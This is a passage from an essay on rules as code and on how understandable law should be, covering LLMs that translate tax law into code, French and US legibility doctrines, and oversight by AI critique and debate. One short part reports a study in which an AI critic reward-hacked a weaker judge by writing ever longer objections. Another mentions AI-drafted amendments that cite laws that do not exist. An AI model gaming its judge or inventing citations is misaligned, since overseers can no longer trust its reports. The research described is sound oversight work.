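The half-price discount for speeding fines is a good provision to start with, because its result is a sum of money. A driver qualifies by paying within fourteen days after receiving the notice, unless she received another one "in the previous twelve months" or the offence took place near a school.

The coder then defines the terms. The program needs the penalty and the dates of the offence, the notice, the payment and any other notice. "Near a school" is hard to define because the law gives no distance. If the coder chose 200 metres, the program would apply a figure that no legislator voted for. It is safer to have an official answer yes or no and let the program continue from there.

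Next, the coder writes the general rule and its exceptions:

```
amount owed = penalty

if payment date is at most 14 days after notice date:
    amount owed = half the penalty

    exception: if the driver received another notice
               in the 12 months before [WHICH DATE?]:
        amount owed = penalty

    exception: if the offence took place near a school:
        amount owed = penalty
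```

The code has a gap because the law is ambiguous. The "previous twelve months" could be counted back from the offence, the new notice or even the payment. Most readers would not notice the ambiguity, but the program can't run until somebody chooses which date to count from.

Test cases show why the choice matters. Suppose a driver with a $200 penalty committed the offence on 1 March 2026, far from any school, received the notice on 14 March and paid on 20 March. What she owes depends on when she received another notice:

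| Other notice | Counting back from the offence | Counting back from the new notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 1 June 2025 | $200 | $200 |
| 10 March 2025 | $200 | $100 |
| 5 March 2026 | $100 | $200 |

The last step is to compare these results with the text. If the bill has not passed, legislative counsel can ask its sponsor which column she wants and change the wording. If it is already law, the coder has to pick a column, record the choice and be ready to change it if a court disagrees.

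Testing a legal program against expected answers only works if someone other than the coder decides those answers. A coder who wrongly counts a period back from the offence will probably repeat the error when she writes the expected answers, so the program will pass every test despite the error. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, avoided this by encoding the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, then comparing the results with 10,901 annual disclosures in which listed companies stated their own status.

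A clause in the addenda to an amending decree, not in the main text, let some companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Adding it to the encoding raised agreement with the disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90% in the years it covered. The encoding also exposed an ambiguity about whether those companies could then claim an ordinary three-year grace period. Bae found no official answer. In 130 of the 189 cases where it made a difference, the companies' disclosures fitted the reading that they could not. This is evidence of how companies applied the rule, but a court could still decide otherwise.

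### Catala and RegelSpraak

Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, while programmers often do the reverse. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts the gain from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and deny the exemption to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. If a programmer rearranged these rules to suit an ordinary programming language, a lawyer would find it hard to check the code against the statute paragraph by paragraph.

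Catala is a programming language that lets coders keep the statute's order. They place each piece of code beside the paragraph it implements, and an exception can override an earlier rule. When the legislature amends a paragraph, the coders know which code to look at. A lawyer and a programmer normally write the code together. They begin by declaring every person, date and amount the rule depends on, many of which the statute leaves implicit.

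Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps in translating Catala into a conventional program are correct, but the proof doesn't establish that the lawyer and the programmer understood the statute. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a tool for generating test cases for Catala programs, warns that translating law into code requires interpretation, so even a careful pair can get it wrong.

RegelSpraak, which the Dutch tax authority uses, is a controlled form of Dutch. Its sentences look ordinary but follow a fixed pattern, with a result, the word "if" and then the conditions. An English imitation of the discount might be:

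> The amount owed by a driver is half the penalty if the payment date is at most 14 days after the notice date.

Diver writes in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the authority uses RegelSpraak to apply tax rules in its internal systems and on its website, and to make annual budget changes easier to implement. Someone who can't program will probably find RegelSpraak easier to follow than Catala. But a RegelSpraak rule is a rewritten version of the law, so a reader who wants to check it also needs the original, whereas Catala's format puts the original text and the code side by side.

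### Deployments and the errors they found

New Zealand's Better Rules programme began the modern practice in 2018, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The programme brings policy officials, legislative drafters and software developers together while they are still working out the rules. The Australian state of New South Wales encoded a regulation on community gaming in 2020, and its fair trading agency built a compliance tool on the code. The French finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala. Most projects elsewhere are still pilots and concentrate on detailed rules, such as those for calculating tax and deciding who can claim a benefit. In California, the company Symbium has encoded permit rules to automate approval of home solar panels, as Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*.

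Encoding a law a second time has exposed at least one error in existing software, though accounts differ on which software. Merigoux and colleagues report that their Catala version of French family benefits revealed a bug in the official implementation. Bae says the error was a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source system for calculating taxes and benefits, and that the Catala version matched the official simulator.

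Other projects exposed disagreements about the law itself. Bae cites an Australian study in which legally trained coders encoded the Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on its key terms. In Italy, a researcher encoded competing readings of the electoral law and ran them on the 2022 results. Different deputies won seats depending on the reading, and one reading reproduced the official outcome.

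The software behind Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, shows why outsiders might want to see the code. Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, which found that the software's version of the law differed from the legislation. If the government had published the code with test cases, welfare advisers could have looked for differences before their clients lost money.

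### How well LLMs turn law into code

Encoding law by hand is slow and expensive. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report in *Law And Order* that Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. LLMs could make the work much cheaper.

Results from 2025 were promising but limited. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, given a few examples, translated French tax law into Catala with 88.8% of the code syntactically valid. That only means the code followed the language's grammar, so a program that gave the speeding discount to the wrong drivers could still be valid. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models were much better at encoding tax rules without a hand-made translation to work from, and judged OpenAI's o3 good enough to suggest that LLMs could do part of the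 job.

Han and colleagues tested newer models on US tax forms and their instructions. Each model first translated them into a program in one attempt. The researchers then tried two ways of correcting the program. In self-debugging, the model revised the program after seeing what happened when it ran. In cell-by-cell repair, software compared every box on the form with the answers in human-written example returns, and the model rewrote only the code for the wrong boxes. The table gives the share of new returns that each program got entirely right:

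| Model | One attempt | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best current models can therefore write very accurate tax software. The paper promotes cell-by-cell repair, but that method clearly beat self-debugging only for GPT-5.5 and did worse for three other models. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports 51 test returns but every score in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits 40 returns and not 51.

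Tax forms are much easier to encode than statutes, because the tax agency has already interpreted the law and broken it into steps. But its instructions can depart from the law, as Blank and Osofsky found with other IRS guidance, and a program that followed them perfectly would copy the mistake. The repair methods also need worked examples for the LLM to correct its code against. Accountants and programmers have produced many worked tax returns, but a new statute has no examples, so someone would first have to work them out by hand.

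LLMs agree much less when they work from legislation. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine models to turn ten provisions of EU law into yes-or-no conditions. For each pair of encodings, a solver program searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one combination.

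One disagreement concerned the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data. Four models treated an exception for law enforcement as covering any police use, and four applied it only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause. Another disagreement arose because one model wrongly required two conditions in a consumer law where either was enough.

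The advantage of this method over asking a panel of LLMs about a list of cases is that the solver finds the difficult cases itself, so the result doesn't depend on which cases the researchers choose. An LLM can then turn those cases into short stories for a lawyer to judge. But the solver can't find a mistake that both encodings share, and Vernie and Grabmair found one such mistake by reading the encodings. Their models were given only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult, so better-informed models might disagree less.

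*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared LLM encodings of a Dutch planning law with 95 hand-made ones. Telling the models which inputs and outputs to use made their encodings 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the hand-made ones. But similarity in structure turned out to be a different measure from similarity in outcomes, so a reviewer who compares only the structure of two encodings could miss a difference in what people owe.

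### Proposals for computable regulations

Proposals published in 2026 differ in how much law they would encode. Ho and colleagues, who built the tool behind San Francisco's clean-up of reporting rules, suggest a "computable statutes pilot". Drafters would tag reporting duties, expiry dates, definitions and cross-references when a law passes. The tags would let software list every provision that depends on the one a legislator wants to change, but they would not calculate anything.

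Chaudhri and colleagues propose executable versions of rules that are precise and measurable, while keeping the ordinary text as the authoritative source of legal meaning. They also warn that computing can entrench a bad rule by making it easier to follow, and they want governments to first ask whether the rule needs reform.

*Law at the Speed of AI* would allow the code some legal authority. Under its "paired method", drafters attach code only to provisions they can express as rules, and the code has whatever authority the legislation gives it. Drafters therefore don't have to restate the full meaning of a provision in code.

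A speeding Act could use the idea to protect drivers. It could require the transport agency to publish its discount program, and bar the agency from demanding more from anyone who paid the amount the program calculated. A court that found the program departed from the Act would follow the Act and order the agency to correct the code for future cases. Taxpayers who rely on faulty IRS guidance usually bear the loss, but under this clause the government would lose $100 whenever the program wrongly gave a driver the discount. That would give the government a reason to test the program properly.

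### The COHUBICOL objections

Diver's study is part of COHUBICOL, a research project on how computing affects the protection that law gives people. Diver argues that rules as code should never have legal effect, which would rule out even this limited clause.

Diver worries that code resembling ordinary language can mislead people. People can argue about what a sentence in a statute means in a particular case, but a RegelSpraak sentence has a single meaning when it runs. A driver who reads "near a school" may not realise that the program measures 200 metres on a map. Diver suggests that code should perhaps look more technical so that nobody mistakes it for the law.

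People can also miss mistakes in readable code. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala's wording with lawyers, who confirmed that its heavy use of keywords made the code easier to read. But a lawyer could follow every line of the discount program and still not notice that it counts the twelve months from the wrong date.

Encoding also gives programmers some of the power to interpret law. A programmer at the transport agency could decide which date the twelve months run from, and the software might apply that decision to thousands of drivers before a judge considered it. If the judge disagreed, someone at the agency would have to interpret the judgment and change the code.

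Maintenance is another burden, because every amendment and important court decision may require new code, and encoding one provision can mean encoding others it depends on. People can notice that an old rule no longer makes sense and ignore it, whereas an outdated program will keep issuing wrong bills. Diver also fears that lawmakers will come to favour policies that are easy to encode. New Zealand's Better Rules team found that encoding is difficult when officials haven't planned for it from the start, which gives lawmakers a reason to favour such policies.

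Supporters can reply that the text should stay authoritative and the code should serve as a test of it. *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn’t write the rules* takes this position and argues that computer analysis cannot make a policy decision legitimate. Diver accepts much of this. Checking a bill's logic during drafting can remove mistakes, and the result is still ordinary text that people can interpret and contest.

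The reply is convincing for code that drafters use before a law passes, but weaker once an agency uses the code to send out bills. If few drivers appeal, most effectively owe whatever the program calculates, regardless of what authority the Act gives it. Robodebt caused harm this way, although the law never authorised its calculation.

An agency that handles thousands of fines will write software for them whether or not it publishes the code, and its programmers will have to interpret the law to do so. Publishing the code lets other people challenge those interpretations. It need not add much maintenance if the agency publishes the version it actually runs. A separate public version would take more work to maintain and could end up differing from the one in use.

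### Which laws and readers it suits

Rules as code suits laws whose results follow from facts that someone can record, such as laws on income tax, family benefits, pensions and fixed penalties. It adds little to a "reasonable speed" rule, because an official would still have to decide whether the speed was reasonable and enter that decision into the program.

Many laws mix calculation with judgement. Coders can encode the calculation and leave the judgement as an input. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes such a system for a Dutch insolvency rule, in which the Catala code is written by hand and an LLM supplies only the inputs. A reviewer can check how the answer follows from the inputs, but the LLM's judgements are as hard to check as they would be without the code.

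Legislative counsel probably benefit most, because they can still change the wording when a test case exposes a gap. Auditors and welfare advisers can use published code to check an agency's decisions in bulk, if they can program or pay someone who can. Few legislators will read the code, but any of them could use the four-row table for the speeding discount to decide who should pay $200.

The driver benefits if the program records each rule it applies and prints the reason on her bill. The reason might read: "No discount, because you received another notice on 10 March 2025, less than twelve months before this offence." She could then show that the other notice wasn't hers, or argue that the twelve months should run from the new notice. An LLM can write an equally clear sentence, but the program's sentence would come from the steps that produced the bill.

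Encoding a law doesn't reduce the number of conditions in it. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect legislatures to simplify much, and see better programming tools as the only hope of improvement. Like tax software, those tools could make simplification less likely, because people complain less about rules that a computer applies for them.

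## Legal requirements that law be understandable

Some legal requirements are already meant to oblige legislatures to write law that people can understand, whereas summaries and published code only help people cope with complicated law. These requirements differ in who must be able to understand the text, who checks it, and what happens if it fails.

### The French doctrine of intelligible law

In France, a court called the Constitutional Council can strike down a statute because people would not be able to understand it. The Council can review a statute after Parliament passes it and before the president signs it. Since 1999 it has treated the "accessibility and intelligibility" of law as an objective that Parliament must pursue. Rrapi (2010), in *La Mauvaise Qualité de la Loi*, explains that accessibility concerns whether citizens can find the law, and intelligibility whether they can understand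 it.

The French constitution doesn't mention intelligibility. The Constitutional Council derived the requirement from the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which promises equality before the law and leaves people free to do anything the law does not forbid. Council member Dutheillet de Lamothe (2005) sets out the reasoning in *La sécurité juridique*. These promises could mean little in practice to citizens who don't know enough about the rules that bind them. Parliament must therefore write precise provisions in unequivocal words.

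In the 1999 case, the Council used the new objective to uphold a law that let the government issue nine legal codes itself. The Council accepted this partly because codes make law easier to find. The codes mostly rearranged existing law, so Parliament gave up little control. But a government could use the same argument to justify letting an AI system rewrite a whole code without a parliamentary debate.

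The Council first struck down a provision for unintelligibility in 2003, in a case about what could appear on ballot papers. According to Dutheillet de Lamothe, the provision's vocabulary was imprecise, its paragraphs followed no clear order, and part of it may have had no legal force. It also seemed to be about electing senators but sat in a part of the electoral code that did not apply to them, a fault that no readability formula would have detected.

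### The tax provision that was too complex

Decision 2005-530 DC of 29 December 2005 went further, because the main fault it identified was complexity itself. It concerned article 78 of the 2006 budget, which capped the total benefit a household could get from certain tax breaks. In a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy feared the cap would harm a tax scheme that supported about 65,000 new rental homes a year.

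The cap was hard for taxpayers to plan around. Suppose it was €6,000 and a couple already saved €4,000 through a tax break for childcare. Buying a flat to let would normally save them another €3,000, but the cap would reduce that to €2,000. They would need to know this before buying the flat, and under article 78 they would have had to work it out from a long set of rules that treated different tax breaks differently.

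The Council began from the principle that rules must not be needlessly complex, given their readers' ability to judge what the rules mean for them. It counted both taxpayers and tax officials among the readers of article 78, because taxpayers had to estimate their tax in advance. The article was long, and its provisions were intertwined, as were the many others it referred to. The Council concluded that taxpayers could not understand the article and that even professionals would sometimes find it ambiguous.

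The Council next considered equality. A tax break deliberately treats people differently, and the justification is that it encourages them to do something useful. If taxpayers can't tell what they would gain, they can't respond sensibly to the incentive, and the justification weakens. The Council accepted that a sufficient public interest can justify complexity, but it found none here. The cap would have raised far less money than the same budget gave up in tax cuts.

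The tax authority's computers could presumably have applied article 78, but taxpayers also had to be able to understand it. The decision doesn't settle whether a reliable online calculator would have made the article acceptable. A government could now argue that any taxpayer can ask an AI assistant what a tax break is worth to her. That would meet the Council's concern about planning, but she would still find it hard to check the answer or contest her bill.

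The decision did not rule out the policy. The government said it would look for alternatives with Parliament, which enacted an overall cap on tax breaks in the 2009 budget.

### How much the French doctrine has achieved

In *L'exigence d'accessibilité et d'intelligibilité de la loi*, Benezech (2020) reviewed the doctrine's first twenty years and found only about ten decisions in which the Council struck down provisions on this ground. His list doesn't include the 2005 tax decision, so the exact number depends on how one classifies the Council's reasoning.

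The number could be low because the Council is lenient or because the doctrine has led Parliament to draft more carefully. A paper on the website of the Conseil constitutionnel says that the 1999 decision affected legislative work in practice. Benezech is more sceptical and thinks the doctrine may have strengthened the Council's authority more than it clarified the law.

One of his complaints is that the Council sometimes rescues a statute by announcing how courts must interpret it. The text stays the same, so a citizen who reads the statute without also finding the Council's decision may get the law wrong.

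Only the president, the prime minister, the heads of the two houses of Parliament, or any 60 members of either house can ask the Council to review a new statute. Under a procedure that I-CONnect's *Developments in French Constitutional Law* describes, a citizen in a court case can challenge a statute already in force, but only for infringing constitutional rights and freedoms. The Council has held that intelligibility is an objective for Parliament and that citizens can't normally rely on it in these challenges.

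Benezech also cites the legal scholar Koubi, who argues that the readers who matter are the officials who explain and apply the law, and that the doctrine was never really meant for citizens. The 2005 decision suggests otherwise, at least for rules that require taxpayers to make choices.

The doctrine has had some effect on regulations too. In 2013 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled part of a decree because it referred to an article that did not exist. A court could annul an AI-drafted regulation with an invented citation on the same ground if somebody challenged it.

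The doctrine does much less to limit the amount of law. Rrapi notes that the Council cannot limit how many statutes Parliament passes and can only insist that Parliament present them carefully. The Council could therefore approve a thousand new AI-drafted provisions if each one was clear.

### Vague criminal laws in the United States

American courts have had a doctrine about vague laws since the 1870s. A criminal law is void if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets the police and courts enforce it arbitrarily.

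In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's supreme court struck down a speed law as too vague under the state's constitution. Montana had no fixed daytime limit for cars and only required drivers to go at a "reasonable and proper" speed. A police officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a clear, dry road. The officer was sure that 85 was too fast but could not say what speed would have been acceptable. After the ruling, the state legislature set a limit of 75 miles an hour. Other American courts have upheld similar speed laws.

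Judges can treat their own disagreements as evidence that a law is vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a law that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The court had already tried four times to explain which crimes this covered, and it cited those failed attempts as a reason to strike the phrase down. The Italian researchers measured the same kind of interpretive disagreement among expert readers in their country's courts, but in *Johnson* it had a legal consequence.

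The vagueness doctrine addresses uncertainty, so it does little to limit complexity. The sensor-driven speed limit might well survive a vagueness challenge, because an expert could calculate it exactly even though a driver on the road could not. A legislature concerned only with vagueness can therefore make a law more precise but less legible.

For some complex crimes, American law instead requires the government to prove that the defendant knew of the legal duty they broke. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to wilful tax crimes, explaining that the number of tax laws had made it hard for ordinary citizens to know all their duties. The government therefore can't convict someone of a wilful tax crime for an honest misunderstanding of the law, but the law stays in force and that person may still owe the tax.

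The two countries also review laws at different stages. As Rrapi explains, the French Council usually considers a new statute before anyone has applied it, so its members have to imagine how it might go wrong. American judges rule on real disputes and can often save an unclear law by adopting a narrower meaning, but they usually don't consider the question until somebody faces punishment or the threat of it. They may also decide only that the law is clear enough for the defendant in front of them, leaving its meaning in harder cases open.

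### The Plain Writing Act

Courts review only a small part of the law, and only after it has been written. Procedural duties require officials to take steps to make the law clear while they are drafting it.

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents that explain how to get a benefit, pay a tax or comply with a legal requirement. Agencies must train their staff, put a senior official in charge and publish an annual compliance report. The Act does not cover regulations or statutes. The transport agency could therefore break the Act by sending a driver an incomprehensible letter about her fine, but not by writing an incomprehensible regulation to set the fine.

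The Act also rules out enforcement in court, so the driver could not rely on it to sue over the letter or to raise the letter's wording as a defence.

Blank and Osofsky say the Plain Writing Act is one reason the IRS, the US tax agency, writes the plain-language explanations they criticise for "simplexity", which means making complicated law sound simple without simplifying it. A duty that covers explanations but not the law they explain gives an agency a reason to do this, but gives Congress no reason to simplify the law.

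### Tax complexity analysis

A 1998 law came closer to regulating legislation itself. It requires the nonpartisan staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation to analyze the complexity of widely applicable tax bills, and it requires yearly reports from the IRS. A nonbinding provision adds that Congress's tax committees should hear from the IRS's front-line experts while writing tax law.

Blank and Osofsky found that the IRS took the task seriously at first. Its staff drew up a detailed questionnaire for scoring the burden of a tax rule, with questions such as whether taxpayers would need a worksheet to find out if they qualified. The agency produced reports in 2000 and 2002, one more than Zelenak had counted. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, these two fairly short reports led Congress to adopt many of their main recommendations. The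 IRS then stopped writing them, saying it was meeting the law's aims in other ways, such as through testimony to Congress.

The bill analyses continued but became less useful. The analysis of the 2001 tax cuts was specific enough for a legislator to act on. The committee's staff estimated that a new tax bracket would affect about 100 million returns, and described the extra worksheet taxpayers would need and the new tables employers would have to use.

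In June 2004 the House tax committee published its report on a large bill that changed many parts of individual and business taxation. The report said that no complexity analysis was necessary, because nothing in the bill applied widely enough. The House passed the bill the next day. An analysis of a single provision appeared in October, months after both houses had first passed their versions. It said that the provision would affect "more than 10 percent of small businesses", which could mean 11% or all of them. Congress enacted the provision even though the analysis also warned that Canada had repealed a similar rule because it was so hard to administer.

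The 2017 tax reform created a deduction for business income that could require an owner to work through several thresholds, limits and definitions. In the analysis of the reform, the committee's staff wrongly predicted that no regulations would be necessary to put the deduction into practice, and the government soon had to issue a great many. The staff also said that most individuals would not pay more to have their taxes prepared. That was true because most people don't own a business, but it gave legislators no information about the people who would claim the deduction.

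Blank and Osofsky blame Congress more than the staff, who had little time to study the 2017 bill. Under the 1998 law, Congress should not consider a covered bill without an analysis, but a superficial one is enough to comply. Congress can still pass a bill that a thorough analysis shows to be far too complicated. Congress also failed to provide enough money for the work and imposed no penalty when the IRS stopped reporting.

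Blank and Osofsky propose a separate IRS report on each bill, covering the forms, guidance and disputes the bill is likely to produce. They want Congress to receive it early enough to change the text. Judging by the two IRS reports, this could help, since Congress did respond to specific advice when it had time. An AI system could draft such a report in an hour, so staff could no longer use lack of time as an excuse, but superficial reports would also become easier to produce.

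The four requirements compare as follows:

| Requirement | Who must be able to understand | Who checks, and when | If the text fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French intelligibility doctrine | The people the rule is addressed to | The Constitutional Council, usually before the law takes effect and only if politicians ask | The provision does not take effect, or the Council fixes its meaning |
| US vagueness doctrine | Ordinary people | Judges, usually once somebody faces punishment | The law is void, or judges read it narrowly |
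| Plain Writing Act | The readers of an agency's documents | The agency itself, every year | No legal penalty |
| Tax complexity analysis | Nobody in particular | Congressional tax staff, often just before the final vote | Congress can pass the bill anyway |

Of the four requirements, the two with real consequences apply late and rarely, and the two that apply routinely have almost no consequences. None of them obliges anyone to test the text on the people who will have to read it.

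### Disclosure of AI use in the European Parliament

Newer rules about AI in lawmaking mostly regulate how people produce a text and contain little about whether others can understand it. The European Parliament, for example, has some such rules in force and is preparing others.

*Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that don't exist. At an event at the European Parliament on 4 November 2026, Metsola, its president, told members that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace a real debate with colleagues. She did not call for a ban. According to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, she accepts that AI can help to draft amendments.

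In November 2026, the position was this:

- **In force:** Parliament's staff have had to label work they produce with AI since 2024. Members have no such duty for their amendments, questions or speeches.
- **Planned:** Officials are preparing guidelines for the Parliament's leadership. These would ask people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out.
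- **Undecided:** To bind members, the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure, which would go through its constitutional affairs committee.

The gap matters because members table the amendments. An aide who drafts one with AI has to label it, but a member who does the same does not have to.

Disclosing who wrote a text doesn't make it understandable. If an amendment sets a speed limit by a formula with six cross-references, the label "drafted with AI" won't help anyone work out the limit. The formula would be just as hard to follow if a human had written it.

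A label can still help reviewers decide what to read closely, but it will probably become less useful as more people draft with AI. Suppose the Parliament's lawyers can check 200 of 2,000 amendments in detail. If 250 have an AI label, the lawyers can check most of those for invented laws. But if 1,800 have one, the label barely helps them choose which amendments to check.

If a label brings extra scrutiny, members may have a reason to hide their use of AI. A councillor in Porto Alegre, for example, concealed ChatGPT's role in his bill until it had become law. A simple label also doesn't distinguish a member who had AI correct her grammar from one who let it choose the policy.

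Parliaments could make disclosure more informative by requiring staff to publish the instructions they give AI systems. Legislators could then compare those instructions with what the text does. They might see that a staffer asked for a $1,000 benefit and got a deduction worth $220. This would make the clause easier to check but no easier to read. Staff might resist, because early instructions can reveal a negotiating position.

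### Human responsibility

Metsola also said that elected members remain responsible for every decision. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain members' job, although AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. These statements describe members' existing responsibility and create no new penalty for those who don't read what they submit.

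Some proposals would go further and require a named person to approve each AI-assisted text. That would stop people from blaming the software for an error. But like disclosure, it wouldn't ensure that anyone understands the text, including the person who signs it.

Responsibility improves understanding only if the responsible person bears some of the burden of a mistake. Chiocchetti described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers bore most of the burden because they needed two days to prove the advice wrong. The Parliament could change this by letting its lawyers return an amendment unread if the member could not identify the laws it cited. It could also require the member to answer questions about the amendment in committee. The member would then have a reason to understand it, and colleagues would also learn something from a refusal to answer.

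### Limits on what AI may do

Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) sets out a proposal by Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, to limit the functions AI may perform in lawmaking. Under his proposal, AI may help inform legislators, for example by finding, comparing and explaining information. It should not take over legislative judgement, which includes balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. The proposal does not bind any parliament.

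One of his reasons is that AI systems learn from the past, while legislators decide what the future should be like. An AI system can report how other countries have regulated speed limiters, but legislators can't learn from that record how much risk their own voters ought to accept.

The distinction between technical help and political choices is clear for a research memo but much less clear for drafting. A staffer who asks for help wording a tax benefit seems to want only technical help, but choosing between a deduction and a grant is political. Explaining a bill involves judgement too, because an AI system that summarises it has to decide which exceptions a legislator needs to know about.

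Under Zamboni's rule, elected people could therefore cast every vote and still not understand the text they are voting on. Legibility would improve more if drafters had to list the choices an AI system made while wording a bill, so that legislators could settle them. A list of ten choices in plain language is much easier to review than the bill. The list would be reliable only if somebody checked it against the text, because the system could leave out the most important choice.

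### Legislative approval of government AI systems

AI can also change how a law works after it passes, when an agency uses AI to decide cases. Another proposal would require a legislature to approve any major government AI system before an agency uses it. This rule would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt if it also covered simpler automated systems.

Narrower versions already exist in some American cities. Since 2019, San Francisco departments have generally needed the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before they use surveillance technology. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the rule for the police, who can now use some new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy. These rules are mainly about privacy and don't require the technology's decisions to be understandable.

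Approval is open to the same objection as disclosure, since legislators can approve a system without knowing how it will decide cases. But they can still set conditions when they vote. For example, the legislature could require a transport agency to publish an LLM's instructions before letting it decide contested speeding fines. If the instructions told the model to give priority to road safety whenever the evidence is unclear, legislators could see that and decide whether they wanted the rule.

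They would also have to specify when the agency must return to the legislature for another vote. An agency may switch to a new model several times a year, and two models can apply the same instructions differently. Legislators who had to vote on every update would soon stop reading them, but if they voted only once, the agency would end up using a system they had never approved. The legislature could instead require a new vote whenever the agency changed the instructions, or when a new model decided more than a set share of past cases differently.

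## Testing legibility as a method of scalable oversight

France's Constitutional Council can strike down a law that people cannot understand, but nobody has to test whether readers understand a bill before it passes. Such tests would matter more if AI systems wrote much of the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions, and two of their proposals support the idea of such tests.

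Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a proxy for how well people can understand it, alongside other signs of human political influence, such as how large a role AI plays in legal processes and how well democratic mechanisms still work. They also propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can continue to navigate the law on their own. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests. They don't specify how to measure understanding or how much of it to require.

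A government could give legislators the same kind of reading test every year on a sample of new provisions. If their scores fell as AI drafting spread, that would be much more direct evidence of a problem than an increase in complexity. Complexity alone would be a poor warning sign, because US federal statutes were growing steadily long before LLMs could draft law, and detailed law can increase human control by limiting officials' discretion.

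### Why a legibility requirement is a form of oversight

Most methods of scalable oversight help the person who checks AI work, whereas a legibility requirement makes the work itself easier to check. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI answers. They call an answer legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check, and compare this with the demand that courts write clear opinions.

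Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reached its answer. Legibility is a more modest goal than understanding the model, because someone reviewing an AI-drafted speeding bill needs to be able to spot a mistake in it but doesn't need to know why the model chose those words.

A legibility requirement can also be combined with help for the checker. A bill may be too long for a legislator to check alone but clear enough to check if an AI system points out where to look. Researchers have tested several ways of giving this help, mostly on mathematics and factual questions.

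### AI critique

In AI critique, one model does the work and another model, or the same one in a new role, looks for mistakes in it. The method relies on mistakes often being easier to confirm than to find. A critic reading the half-price discount for speeding fines might point out that "previous twelve months" is ambiguous and describe a driver whose fine depends on how it is read. Legislative counsel might never have thought of that driver but could confirm the problem in a minute.

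*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were checking facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, label and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A critic for bills should therefore probably show the clause and a worked case, and leave out any overall verdict such as "92% clear".

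Critics can also mislead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to persuade a weaker AI judge that solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. A parliamentary committee might face the same trade-off. It would stop reading if it received 40 pages of AI objections to every clause, but with a 150-word limit it might miss a flaw that took a page to explain.

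### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is trying to expose it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people. The questions covered 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides for three turns of up to 100 words each. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the participant could question the adviser.

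| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

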